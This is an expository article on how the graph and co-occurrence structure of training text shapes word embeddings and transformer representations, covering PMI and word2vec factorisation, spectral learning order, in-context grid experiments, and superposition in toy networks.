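# How the structure of training data shapes what a model represents

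## Training text as a graph, and what a model represents

A language model is a program with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets them by having the model predict words in a large body of text, the training corpus. A corpus has structure beyond its size and vocabulary. Some words appear mostly near each other, while a few appear next to almost any word. Some facts share people and places with many other facts, while others share none. Researchers study how training on these patterns shapes the vectors a model computes internally, and how those vectors affect what the model can do.

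Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, trained separate versions of RoBERTa, a model that learns by filling in hidden words, on 16 gigabytes of books and Wikipedia and on altered copies of that text. They made one copy, the same length as the original, by drawing words at random in proportion to their original frequencies. This preserved word frequencies but removed any tendency for particular words to appear near each other. After further training on ordinary language tasks, such as judging whether two sentences are paraphrases, the model trained on this copy scored 18 points lower on average than the model trained on natural text. On most tasks it did about as well as a network with no pretraining.

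Resampling destroys word order too, so the team also made a copy in which they only shuffled the words inside each sentence. That cost 3.3 points on average. Most of the damage, then, came from losing the information about which words share a sentence. (Order still matters: the task training used normal sentences, from which a model can pick up order late, and on judgements of grammatical acceptability the shuffled-text model's score fell from about 52 to 31, with wide variation between runs.)

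The result is less clear when models are scored by how well their internal vectors predict human brain responses to sentences. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (Parra, 2026) applied this score to small GPT-2 models trained on simple stories. Permuting words within their part-of-speech classes lowered the score of 0.107 by 0.007, a difference indistinguishable from noise with three training runs per condition. The models trained on the two corpora may still differ in ways this score didn't detect.

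### Four graphs in one corpus

A graph is a set of nodes with edges between them. The same corpus can yield at least four graphs, which may differ in structure.

In the co-occurrence graph, the nodes are words or tokens (a token is the word or word fragment that a model reads as one unit), and the weight of an edge is how often its two nodes appear within some window of each other. The next-token graph, or bigram graph, has the same nodes, but its edges have a direction. The weight of the edge from "of" to "the" is the number of times "the" comes immediately after "of". In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) built a next-token graph from a large set of educational web pages. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, they found about 130 million distinct pairs and kept the roughly 33 million that occurred more than five times. The remaining pairs average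 about 650 successors per token and make up only 1.3 per cent of all possible pairs.

A knowledge graph leaves out the wording of the text. Its nodes are entities and its labelled edges are facts, such as (Paris, capital of, France). The word "of" has an enormous number of edges in the bigram graph but is not a node in the knowledge graph. *When Do Hallucinations Arise?* (2026) examines a knowledge graph that people extracted by hand from DocRED, a collection of documents. A standard algorithm splits this graph clearly into groups of closely connected entities, but the analysis removes isolated nodes first, so the groups include only entities linked by a fact to at least one other.

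In the fourth graph, the nodes are whole documents. An edge is either a hyperlink from one page to another or a similarity score between two texts. On the web, incoming links are spread very unevenly, and a few pages receive a great many.

### The vocabulary, on six nodes

A small graph can illustrate most of the terms that researchers use for these graphs. It has two triangles, one with nodes 1, 2 and 3 and the other with nodes 4, 5 and 6, and an edge between 3 and 4. In a co-occurrence graph, nodes 1 to 6 could stand for the words *harbour*, *tide*, *salt*, *pepper*, *oven* and *flour*, in that order.

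The **degree** of a node is the number of edges it has. *Salt* and *pepper* have degree 3, and the other nodes have degree 2. A **hub** is a node whose degree is far above what is typical for its graph. This graph has no hubs, since 3 is not far above 2, but "the" is a hub in any English co-occurrence graph. A **community** is a group of nodes with many more edges inside the group than to the rest of the graph. Each triangle here is a community, with three edges inside and one leading out.

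The **clustering coefficient** of a node is the share of pairs of its neighbours that are joined by an edge. For *harbour* it is 1, because its only two neighbours, *tide* and *salt*, share an edge. *Salt* has three neighbours, *harbour*, *tide* and *pepper*, and only one of the three possible pairs, *harbour* and *tide*, shares an edge, so its coefficient is 1/3.

**Centrality** scores measure how important a node's position is. Betweenness counts the shortest paths between other nodes that pass through a given node. *Salt* lies on the shortest path for 6 of the 10 pairs of other nodes, and *harbour* for none, although their degrees differ by only one. Katz centrality counts walks of every length that end at a node, giving longer walks less weight. PageRank is the share of time a random surfer would spend at a node by mostly following edges and occasionally jumping to a random node.

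Matrices make the global shape of the graph computable. The **adjacency matrix** $A$ has a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge and a 0 elsewhere (or the edge weights, in a weighted graph). The **graph Laplacian** is the diagonal matrix of degrees minus $A$:

$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 2&-1&-1&0&0&0\\ -1&2&-1&0&0&0\\ -1&-1&3&-1&0&0\\ 0&0&-1&3&-1&-1\\ 0&0&0&-1&2&-1\\ 0&0&0&-1&-1&2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its use comes from an identity. If $x$ assigns a number to each node, then

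$$x^\top L x = \sum_{\text{edges } ij} (x_i - x_j)^2,$$

so the Laplacian measures how much the numbers change along the edges. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only stretches or shrinks, the eigenvalue is the factor, and the **spectrum** is the full list of eigenvalues. Here the spectrum is 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. The eigenvalue 0 belongs to the assignment that gives every node the same number, which changes along no edge. The next eigenvalue is exactly $(5-\sqrt{17})/2$, and its eigenvector is proportional to

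$$(1,\; 1,\; 0.56,\; -0.56,\; -1,\; -1).$$

Among all assignments of a given length that average to zero, this one changes least along the edges. Its values are nearly equal within each triangle and change most on the single edge between them, so its signs separate the sea words from the kitchen words, even though the calculation's input didn't include the two groups. *Using eigenvectors of the bigram graph to infer morpheme identity* applied the idea to real words in 2002, with the aim of placing words with similar syntactic behaviour near each other on a two-dimensional map.

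Replacing edges 1–2 and 5–6 with 1–5 and 2–6 makes *harbour* a neighbour of *oven* and *tide* a neighbour of *flour*. Every node keeps its degree, but both triangles disappear, so every clustering coefficient drops to 0. The second eigenvalue rises from 0.44 to 1, and its eigenvector becomes $(1, -1, 0, 0, 1, -1)$, which groups *harbour* with *oven* and *tide* with *flour*.

### Text as a random walk

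These six-node graphs can also generate text. Start at a node, write down its word, move to a neighbour at random, write down that word, and go on. The result is a random walk, and the same procedure on a bigram graph is what it means to sample from a bigram model, a model that picks each token by looking only at the one before. If $W_{uv}$ is the number of times that token $u$ follows token $v$, the walker at $v$ moves to $u$ with probability

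$$p(u \mid v) = \frac{W_{uv}}{\sum_{u'} W_{u'v}}.$$

After many steps, the share of time the walker spends at each node settles to a fixed value. Together these shares are called the stationary distribution, which for bigram text is the table of word frequencies. On an undirected graph where the walker is equally likely to take any edge from its current node, a node's share is its degree divided by twice the number of edges. The graph here has seven edges, so *salt* makes up 3/14 of the text and *harbour* 2/14.

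Because the formula depends only on degrees, the two-triangle graph and its rewired version produce texts with identical word frequencies but different word orders. On average, one step in seven passes between the sea words and the kitchen words in the two-triangle text, compared with three in seven in the rewired text. In general, a walker on a graph with communities tends to stay in a dense group for many steps before leaving, as *Recurrent Modular Structure in Spiking Neural Network Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, so the walk reveals the communities. People are also sensitive to this difference. In *Network constraints on learnability of probabilistic motor sequences* (2017), participants practised movement sequences that followed either a graph with communities or a lattice with the same degrees, and they learned faster on the graph with communities.

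The next word in real text depends on much more than the last one, so a walk on a bigram graph only approximates real text. Barkeshli and colleagues, who use such walks to study how loss falls with model and data size, estimate that even an ideal predictor would have a loss per token of about 5.4 on their bigram text and 3.2 on the natural text it is based on. An n-gram model that uses more of the preceding words closes some of this gap, but its graph needs edges that join three or more nodes at once.

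### From prediction to vectors

Most current language models are trained by next-token prediction. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the token that came next. Gradient descent then computes which way to change each parameter to lower the loss, moves every parameter a small step that way, and repeats this on new text.

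A model trained on text from a random walk reaches the lowest possible loss by reproducing the transition probabilities. A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, can find this solution. It uses attention to draw on earlier positions in the text, and *Towards Understanding Transformers in Learning Random Walks* (2025) reports that a one-layer transformer learns to attend to the node just before the one it must predict. Models seem to learn word frequencies, which roughly correspond to the degrees of nodes in the graph, before they learn the edges between nodes. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) tracked four language models during training and found that the predictions of all four approached raw word frequencies early on, before other information became more important.

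The loss has no term for how a model arranges its internal vectors, but the arrangement still reflects the graph, partly because the model lacks room to store every transition separately. A model stores one vector per token, the token's **embedding**, as a row in a large table. GPT-2 small has 768 numbers in each row, so for 50,257 tokens the table holds about 39 million numbers, while a full table of transition probabilities would need 2.5 billion. Tokens therefore have to share directions, and sharing raises the loss least among tokens that behave alike. In line with this, *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) found that word vectors form clusters by meaning when the space is small, and that the clusters weaken as it grows. The clusters returned in the larger space when training penalised large weights, so lack of room is not the only cause.

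A token has the same embedding wherever it occurs, so "May" has one embedding for both the month and the verb. The vectors that a transformer computes in its later layers, called **activations**, depend on the surrounding text. In an example from *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026), a prompt makes clear that "May" means the month, and the arrangement of the vectors for the twelve months becomes more circular from layer to layer. The term "representation" covers both embeddings and activations.

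People can't view 768 dimensions directly, so researchers rely mainly on two tools. One is **principal component analysis**, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. These directions are called components, and plotting the vectors along the first two produces the flat pictures of circles and grids common in this literature. Such a picture shows the largest sources of variation but can hide the rest.

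A **linear probe** is a weighted sum of a vector's entries, with weights that the researcher fits to predict a known property, such as the year a token names. If the probe also works on tokens it was not fitted on, the property is present in the vectors in a simple form. A close fit to the training examples is not enough to show this. When Karkada and colleagues gave a probe for years as many components as it had training examples, it fitted those examples almost perfectly, but its error on new years rose sharply.

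### Having a structure and using it

Neither tool shows that the model uses what it represents. The clearest evidence on this comes from experiments that put a graph into the prompt. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed unrelated everyday words such as "apple" and "sand" on a square grid, took a random walk over it, and gave the resulting list to Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model. When the list was long enough, the activations for the words formed the grid. To check this without relying on pictures, the team computed the Laplacian sum from the six-node example, with activation vectors in place of single numbers (the Dirichlet energy). It reached its minimum shortly before the model became good at naming a valid next word. Disturbing the top components also hurt those predictions, which is preliminary evidence that the model was using the grid.

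A model may use the grid to continue the walk and for little else. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) call a representation *deployable* in a context if it plays a causal role in the model's response, and *inert* otherwise. They repeated the experiment with four open models. The models continued the walk correctly when it was in their own half-finished answer, but struggled when it was in the user's message and they had to start a new reply, although the grid in their activations was at least as clear.

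In a harder task, the models had to work out a rule from examples, such as "go to the word two rows down", and apply it to a new word. They reached about 40 per cent accuracy on a four-by-four grid and mostly did worse on larger grids. When the rule is a single step, naming a neighbour at random is right about 30 per cent of the time. Some of the same models passed 75 per cent when the prompt gave the coordinates of every word, so difficulty with the rule can't explain the whole failure. Reasoning models from 2025, including GPT-5, had some success when the words lay on a line but failed on grids. A plot of a neat grid is therefore weak evidence about what a model can do.

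In both experiments the model's parameters never changed. **In-context learning** uses examples in the prompt without changing the weights, and it lasts only as long as the prompt. **In-weights learning** stores information in the parameters during training, so every later prompt can use it. The same vectors can hold structure from both. Llama learned in training to represent the days of the week as a ring in its activations. When Park and colleagues gave it a prompt that connected the days in a scrambled order, the old ring stayed in the top two principal components and the new one appeared in the third and fourth. Once the prompt was long enough, the model's answers followed the new order, even though the old ring was still the more visible structure.

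Memorising the training data and learning to copy from the prompt can compete during training. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) analyses a two-layer transformer trained to complete a pair of tokens that appeared earlier in the prompt. Some tokens have a usual partner across the training data, which the model can memorise. For the rare part of the data, only copying from the prompt works. The model memorises first, which lowers the loss and so shrinks the gradient that would build the copying mechanism. Copying still emerges, but later than it would if the model trained only on the rare data, and the delay grows as the rare share of the data shrinks.

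## From word co-occurrence to embedding directions

Word2vec, which Mikolov and colleagues published in 2013, learns one vector per word. It has no attention or stacked layers, ignores word order, and can't generate sentences. Researchers have come closer to calculating its vectors directly from corpus counts than to calculating any transformer's representations that way.

### What word2vec factorises

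The program moves a window along the text and collects pairs of a word and one of its neighbours in the window. For every real pair, it creates $k$ false ones by combining the same word with words drawn at random according to their frequency. Each word $i$ has one vector, $w_i$, as the central word and another, $c_i$, as a neighbour. The model scores a pair $(i, j)$ by the dot product $x = w_i \cdot c_j$ (the sum of the entry-by-entry products) and converts the score into a probability that the pair is real, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. Training raises the score for real pairs and lowers it for false ones.

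Write $P_{ij}$ for the share of all collected pairs that consist of words $i$ and $j$, and $P_i = \sum_j P_{ij}$ for the share of word $i$. If words fell into the text independently of each other, $P_{ij}$ would equal $P_iP_j$. The part of the training objective that depends on a single pair is

$$P_{ij}\log\sigma(x) + k\,P_iP_j\log\sigma(-x).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $e^x = P_{ij}/(k P_iP_j)$, so the best score is

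$$w_i\cdot c_j = \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j} - \log k .$$

Levy and Goldberg derived this formula in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014). The first term is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words, an older measure of association. It is 0 for a pair that occurs exactly as often as expected by chance, and about 0.69 for a pair that occurs twice as often. A table of dot products is the product of two smaller matrices, one holding the $w$ vectors and the other the $c$ vectors. Word2vec therefore factorises the PMI table, up to a constant, without building it.

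The formula holds only if each dot product can vary independently of the others, which in general requires vectors with about as many entries as the vocabulary has words. Levy and Goldberg's Wikipedia vocabulary had 189,533 words, and their longest vectors had 1,000 entries. With $k=1$, the trained vectors missed the best possible value of the objective by 31 per cent at 100 entries and by 7 per cent at 1,000. The formula also fails for pairs that never occur, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity and the dot product of finite vectors is always finite.

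In practice, the vectors depend on which compressed version of the table training finds. Levy and Goldberg noted that training penalizes errors on frequent pairs more than errors on rare ones, but that doesn't give a formula for the vectors. They also tried compressing a PMI table directly, after replacing its negative entries with zeros. The resulting vectors did at least as well as word2vec's on word similarity but worse on analogy questions ("man is to woman as king is to what?").

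### The matrix M* and its eigenvectors

In *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) simplified the loss and then solved it exactly for vectors with a limited number of dimensions, rather than solving the original loss for unlimited dimensions and compressing the result.

They changed two things about the loss. They replaced the logarithms with a quadratic approximation that is accurate when the dot products are small, as they are early in training. They also reweighted the pairs so that an error on any pair costs the same, for instance by giving each pair the weight $1/(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)$. This sounds drastic, but word2vec already has tricks with a similar effect, such as skipping many occurrences of very frequent words. In addition, their model uses a single vector $w_i$ for both roles of a word.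 After some algebra (completing the square), the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{g}{4}\sum_{i,j}\left(w_i\cdot w_j - M^\star_{ij}\right)^2 + \text{const}, \qquad M^\star_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)},$$

where $g$ is the common weight of all pairs. The numerator of $M^\star_{ij}$ is how far the pair departs from chance, and the denominator is the average of the real and the chance frequency. The entry is 0 for a pair at chance level and $-2$ for a pair that never occurs, and it can't exceed 2. For pairs not too far from chance it is almost the same as PMI, since $\text{PMI} = M^\star + (M^\star)^3/12 + \dots$ The main difference is at the bottom of the scale, where $M^\star$ stops at $-2$ and PMI goes to minus infinity.

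Because $M^\star$ is symmetric, it splits into eigenvectors $\phi_1, \phi_2, \dots$ of length 1 with eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ An eigenvector together with its eigenvalue is called a mode, and $\phi_\mu(i)$ is the entry of mode $\mu$ for word $i$. A standard theorem on matrix approximation (Eckart–Young–Mirsky) then gives the vectors of length $d$ that minimise the loss:

$$w_i = \left(\sqrt{\lambda_1}\,\phi_1(i),\; \sqrt{\lambda_2}\,\phi_2(i),\;\dots,\;\sqrt{\lambda_d}\,\phi_d(i)\right).$$

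Rotating all the vectors together gives an equally good solution and doesn't change the distances or angles between them. Under the formula, each strong pattern in the co-occurrence counts gets its own direction in the embedding space, and the spread of the words along that direction depends on the strength of the pattern. A larger $d$ adds weaker and usually finer patterns. The theorem requires the top $d$ eigenvalues to be non-negative, because a table of the dot products among a set of vectors can't have negative eigenvalues. The matrix for 10,000 Wikipedia words met this requirement, since it had 4,795 non-negative eigenvalues and the embeddings had 200 dimensions.

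In their 2026 paper on symmetry in language statistics, Karkada and colleagues extended the result to models with separate vectors for the two roles, which can also learn modes with negative eigenvalues. The scale factor becomes $\sqrt{|\lambda_\mu|}$, and the model keeps the $d$ modes whose eigenvalues are largest in magnitude. This version requires the second set of vectors to start as a rotated copy of the first. Without that starting point, many differently shaped sets of word vectors give the same dot products, and the counts alone don't determine which set training produces.

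### Six words in two communities

Take the words *harbour*, *tide* and *salt* as one community and *pepper*, *oven* and *flour* as the other, now with simpler counts than in the earlier graph. All six words are equally frequent, so $P_i = 1/6$ and chance level is $P_iP_j = 1/36$. Two words of the same community co-occur 1.5 times as often as chance, and two words of different communities 0.5 times as often. (A word also co-occurs with itself at 1.5 times chance, which keeps the arithmetic clean.) Then

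$$M^\star_{\text{inside}} = \frac{1.5-1}{\tfrac12(1.5+1)} = 0.4, \qquad M^\star_{\text{across}} = \frac{0.5-1}{\tfrac12(0.5+1)} \approx -0.67 .$$

The PMI values would be 0.41 and $-0.69$, so the two measures barely differ here.

The matrix has only two modes with nonzero eigenvalues. One is the community mode, $(1,1,1,-1,-1,-1)/\sqrt6$. Multiplying the matrix by this vector scales the entry for each sea word and each kitchen word by $3\times0.4 + 3\times0.67 = 3.2$, which is the eigenvalue. The other is the uniform mode, in which all six entries are equal, with eigenvalue $3\times0.4 - 3\times0.67 = -0.8$.

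A one-dimensional embedding keeps the community mode. Each word's coordinate has magnitude $\sqrt{3.2}/\sqrt6 \approx 0.73$, with the sea words at $+0.73$ and the kitchen words at $-0.73$ (or the other way round). The signs separate the communities, as they did in the low eigenvector of the Laplacian.

The resulting dot products are 0.53 inside a community and $-0.53$ across communities, compared with targets of 0.4 and $-0.67$. Each is too high by 0.13 because the uniform mode is missing. A model with two sets of vectors and a second dimension could add this mode, but every word would get the same second coordinate, about 0.37, and principal component analysis would remove it by subtracting the mean. More dimensions would still not separate *harbour* from *tide*, because their rows in $M^\star$ are identical.

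The eigenvalue of the community mode also grows with the number of words. With 300 words in each community and the same ratios, the eigenvalue would be 320, but the words would still sit at $\pm0.73$. A pattern can therefore have a large eigenvalue because it is sharp or because many words share it.

### Why strong modes come first

The theorem describes the end of training. Karkada and colleagues also worked out the path to it. Let $v_\mu$ be the sum over all words of the squared coordinate along mode $\mu$, so that $v_\mu$ starts near zero and should end at $\lambda_\mu$. Under gradient descent with very small steps, and in suitable units of time, their solution amounts to

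$$\frac{dv_\mu}{dt} = v_\mu\,(\lambda_\mu - v_\mu).$$

The growth rate contains $v_\mu$ itself because the model predicts with products of its vectors: changing one vector along a direction matters little while the others have almost no extent along it. At first $v_\mu$ grows exponentially at rate $\lambda_\mu$. It then levels off at $\lambda_\mu$, passing the halfway point at about

$$\tau_\mu = \frac{1}{\lambda_\mu}\ln\frac{\lambda_\mu}{v_\mu(0)} .$$

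A mode that starts at $v(0) = 0.001$ and has the eigenvalue 3.2 from the six words is half learned at time 2.5. A mode with the same start and a tenth of that eigenvalue is half learned at time 18. Between those times, the model has essentially a one-dimensional embedding, however long its vectors are. The loss falls in steps, one for each mode, and stopping training early gives about the same vectors as a full run with a smaller $d$.

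The equation assumes that the vectors already lie along the correct eigenvectors when training starts. The team argues that randomly initialized vectors align with these eigenvectors while they are still tiny, after which the equation applies. Their derivation drops terms that shrink with the starting values, and they say the argument still needs a rigorous bound.

### How closely word2vec follows the theory

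The theory assumes the quadratic loss, the reweighting, small starting values and smooth full-corpus gradient descent. The first two change the algorithm, so comparing it with ordinary word2vec matters most for them. Karkada and colleagues trained both versions on 2 billion words of English Wikipedia, and also factorised $M^\star$, PMI and positive PMI (PMI with negative entries set to zero) directly. All the embeddings had 200 dimensions.

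| Method | Analogies correct | Similarity, MEN | Similarity, WordSim353 |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.0% | 0.744 | 0.698 |
| Simplified model, trained | 65.1% | 0.755 | 0.682 |
| $M^\star$, factorised directly | 66.3% | 0.755 | 0.683 |
| Positive PMI, factorised | 50.6% | 0.740 | 0.690 |
| PMI, factorised | 8.4% | 0.448 | 0.221 |

The similarity columns give the rank correlation with human ratings, which is nearly the same for $M^\star$ and positive PMI, but the analogies distinguish them. Plain PMI fails because a least-squares fit uses most of its capacity on rare pairs with very large negative entries. The directions learned by the simplified model also match word2vec's closely, while those from positive PMI diverge from them.

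The strongest directions correspond to the main topics of Wikipedia. The words nearest the first direction are names such as *jones*, *scott* and *frank*, and those nearest the second include *government* and *council*. The third direction is about geography, and the eleventh is about warfare. By the hundredth, the nearest words no longer have an obvious theme.

When the team made the two changes to word2vec separately, the quadratic loss hardly affected how the modes grew. The clean separation into steps came from the reweighting, and in ordinary word2vec the modes mix slightly as they grow. For general pair weights nobody has a formula for the solution, and finding the best factorisation is NP-hard. (They didn't test other embedding methods such as GloVe.)

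Adding modes can also obscure the pattern behind analogies. The difference between the vectors for *went* and *going* should match the difference for other verbs, and most of what these differences share comes from a few strong modes, many of them related to history or change over time. As the embedding gains dimensions, the shared part first becomes clearer and then gets lost in noise from weaker modes. Accuracy often stays high anyway, because the vectors also move apart, leaving fewer other words close to the right answer.

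Korchinski, Karkada and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, offer a reason for the shared part. If words differ in a few yes-or-no attributes, such as plural or female, and each attribute shifts co-occurrence independently, the strongest eigenvectors each encode one attribute. Changing an attribute then moves any word's embedding by the same amount in the same direction. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) also applies the eigenvector theorem, to words that form a taxonomy.

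### Do transformers learn the simple counts first?

A transformer that predicts the next token has a much larger target than $M^\star$. $M^\star$ has two indices, one for each word of a pair, while the target for a model that reads a context of $L-1$ tokens has $L$ indices. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) applies the spectral analysis to a simplified next-token model and finds that concepts again emerge as principal components of the training statistics. Whether the components are learned in sequence depends on the loss. With a squared-error loss they appear one after another, as in word2vec, but with a suitably weighted squared error they all appear at once. Language models use a different loss, for which the learning dynamics have no comparable closed form.

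In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) tested whether real transformers learn simple statistics first. They used Pythia, a family of open language models trained on ordinary text, with checkpoints saved throughout training, and measured the models' loss on artificial text. They generated one kind of artificial text by drawing each token according to its overall frequency, and another from a bigram model. The loss first fell, as expected while a model relies on such simple counts, then rose as the models came to rely on context that the artificial text doesn't have. Later in training it fell again, to below its earlier minimum, because the models had learned to pick up the statistics of the artificial text from the prompt. Without the earlier checkpoints, the low final loss would look as if the models had never moved beyond bigrams.

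The team also proved that n-gram frequencies are moments of the data, as means and covariances are. Each token can be written as a vector with a single 1 at its position in the vocabulary, and a text as these vectors joined end to end. The averages of the entries are then the frequencies of single tokens, and the averages of products of two entries are the frequencies with which two tokens occur together at given positions. The same kind of statistics therefore describes both text and images, and the team found the same fall and rise in image classifiers.

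Other comparisons agree on the broad order. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) tracked how models come to prefer "big red" to "red big". It describes a first phase in which models rapidly pick up single-word and bigram statistics that context does not yet affect. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) measured how much preceding context a model needs to reach 90 per cent of its full predictive performance on individual tokens. The more context a token needed, the later the model learned it on average, and this trend continued beyond 256 tokens of context.

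*The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (2021) provides the closest parallel to word2vec. It compared a small GPT-2 during training with n-gram models and with a version of GPT-2 that had no information about the order of the preceding words. Early in training, GPT-2 behaved more like the version without word order than like the n-gram models, but later this reversed. So for a while the model seems to rely mainly on which words are nearby, which is also all that $M^\star$ records.

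Simple statistics still influence a model's predictions later in training. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) found that the predictions of models of all sizes come to correlate with higher-order n-grams, and that larger models move further away from lower-order ones. But the models still gave frequent words more probability than the preceding four words justified.

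These results don't show that transformers learn the modes of $M^\star$ in order of their eigenvalues, and one older result suggests a different order. *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA* (Saphra and Lopez, 2018) found that recurrent language models, a predecessor of transformers, learn part of speech before topic, whereas the first directions word2vec learns on Wikipedia are topics. The difference probably comes from the task, because a 32-word window gives a lot of information about a passage's topic, while the next word depends heavily on grammar. Both kinds of model could still learn their strongest modes first, but the modes would come from different matrices.

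### Vocabulary embeddings during training

The input embeddings are the part of a transformer most like word2vec, because each token has the same vector in every context. Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training*, followed them through 153 checkpoints of Pythia 12B and 186 of OLMo 7B, another open model. At each checkpoint they computed the distances between word vectors and correlated them with other measures of distance between the same words. They used human similarity ratings and distances between GloVe vectors, which come from co-occurrence counts, to measure meaning. They used categories such as part of speech to measure grammar, with distance 0 between words in the same category.

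The correlation with human ratings was close to its final value within 10,000 training steps. The grammatical correlations peaked at around 15 per cent of training, then stayed roughly level. This timing is consistent with an early phase in which pair statistics shape the word vectors. Input and output embeddings behaved alike. But the study did not compare the embeddings with the eigenvectors of $M^\star$. The embeddings also reflected similarity (*cup* and *mug*) much more than relatedness (*cup* and *coffee*), whereas counts from a wide window should favour relatedness. The narrower, ordered statistics of next-token prediction may better explain what these vectors encode.

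Embeddings of frequent words and of function words such as "the" reached their final arrangement sooner, while those of rare words kept traces of their random starting values to the end of training. This is at least partly because an input vector gets no gradient from a batch of text that doesn't contain its token. In the last 85 per cent of training, the embeddings that moved most were those of rare, often technical words, which moved closer to the embeddings of their own inflected forms.

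There is some more direct evidence that $M^\star$ matters beyond the embedding table. Karkada and colleagues (2026) used it to predict the arrangement of months, years and US states, whose co-occurrence depends mostly on how far apart they are, and found similar shapes in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model. They suggest that language models build their context-dependent representations on top of coarse low-order statistics. This reading is plausible, but the theorem covers only word embedding models.

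### What pair counts leave out

$M^\star$ is symmetric, so it can't record word order. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contribute the same pairs. A bigram table does record order, but only for adjacent words.

Pair counts also mix all the uses of a word, such as the two senses of "May". A transformer can separate them only if the prompt provides context that distinguishes them. When the prompt was only the month's name, the vector for "May" stayed off the circle formed by the other months through all of Gemma's layers.

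Some regularities do not show up in pair counts. For example, a corpus could consist of three-word sentences in which the first word is *left* or *right* and the second is *up* or *down*, with all four combinations equally common. The third word is *yes* after "left up" and "right down", and *no* after the other two. *Yes* and *no* each occur equally often with *left*, *right*, *up* and *down*, so they have identical rows in $M^\star$ and the theory gives them identical vectors. But the first two words together determine the third, and a next-token model lowers its loss by learning to predict it from them.

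The program also misses dependencies longer than the window, because it never collects those pairs. A wider window includes them, but then words several sentences apart count the same as words in the same phrase. Giving distant neighbours less weight, as word2vec does, reduces this problem but also weakens the signal from long dependencies. Karkada and colleagues conjecture that a theory of large language models will need to explain how training learns the full table with $L$ indices. That table is vastly larger than $M^\star$, but nearly all of its entries are empty, which may be why it can be learned.

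## Clusters and communities

In the six-word example, a one-dimensional embedding put all the sea words at one point and all the kitchen words at another because it had room for only one pattern. Language models also have too few dimensions to keep every pattern separate. A **feature** is a property of the input that a model represents, such as the presence of a particular word, and many features each seem to correspond to a direction in the model's activations. A space with 768 dimensions has only 768 directions at right angles to each other, and text has far more features than that. When a model stores more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call **superposition**, some of the directions have to overlap. Which ones overlap depends on how the features occur together in the data.

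### Overlap as noise

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated superposition in very small networks. Each network was trained to compress a set of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them, using a final ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In one experiment, the network had two dimensions for five features of unequal importance, and the team varied how often the features were absent. When the features were always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five in a pentagon.

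When a feature is active, every feature that overlaps with it looks slightly active or slightly negative, an error called interference. The ReLU removes negative interference, and adding a small negative constant before the ReLU can also remove weak positive interference. Interference also matters less when features are rarely active, because few are active at once. In this setting, a network performs best when overlaps are small, so the features spread apart. High-dimensional spaces have room for this because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

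Features that occur together don't necessarily move closer. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, trained a similar network on two sets of 100 features, where each example contained two random features from one set and none from the other. Overlaps between features of different sets varied more than overlaps within a set, and some were very large and negative. A negative overlap of this kind is harmless, because the ReLU removes it and the two features never need to be active together. Features of the same set sometimes do occur together, and the network has to tell them apart. (The note is informal, and its authors ask readers to place little confidence in the results.)

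### How overlap can help

Prieto and colleagues studied data in which many features follow a few shared patterns, and there overlap can improve the reconstruction. Write $d$ for the number of features and $m$ for the number of dimensions (in the previous section, $d$ was the length of the vectors). Let $f_i$ be 1 if word $i$ occurs in a text and 0 otherwise, and let $w_i$ be the word's vector. The network's reconstruction of $f_i$ is

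$$\hat f_i = \text{ReLU}\Big(\|w_i\|^2 f_i + \sum_{j\neq i}(w_i\cdot w_j)\,f_j + b_i\Big).$$

The term $\|w_i\|^2 f_i$ is the signal from the word itself. The sum is the interference from the other words in the text, and $b_i$ is a constant that the network learns.

Suppose *harbour*, *tide* and *salt* always occur together and have to share one dimension. If each word has the coordinate $1/\sqrt3$, every squared length and every dot product is $1/3$. When the three words occur, the signal for *harbour* is $1/3$ and the interference from *tide* and *salt* adds $2/3$, so the reconstruction is 1, as it should be. Without interference, it would be only $1/3$. If *pepper*, *oven* and *flour* also always occur together, they can share a second dimension in the same way. Two dimensions then reconstruct all six words perfectly, and the network doesn't need the ReLU.

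More generally, the network can represent the data without loss if the covariance matrix, the table of how the features vary together, has rank at most $m$. The rank is the number of independent patterns needed to describe the matrix. Some choice of weights then makes the matrix of all dot products, $P$, project the data onto exactly these patterns. With these weights, the interference on word $i$ is $(1-P_{ii})f_i$, which is proportional to the word's own value. In the example $P_{ii}=1/3$, and the interference supplies the remaining two thirds of the word's value.

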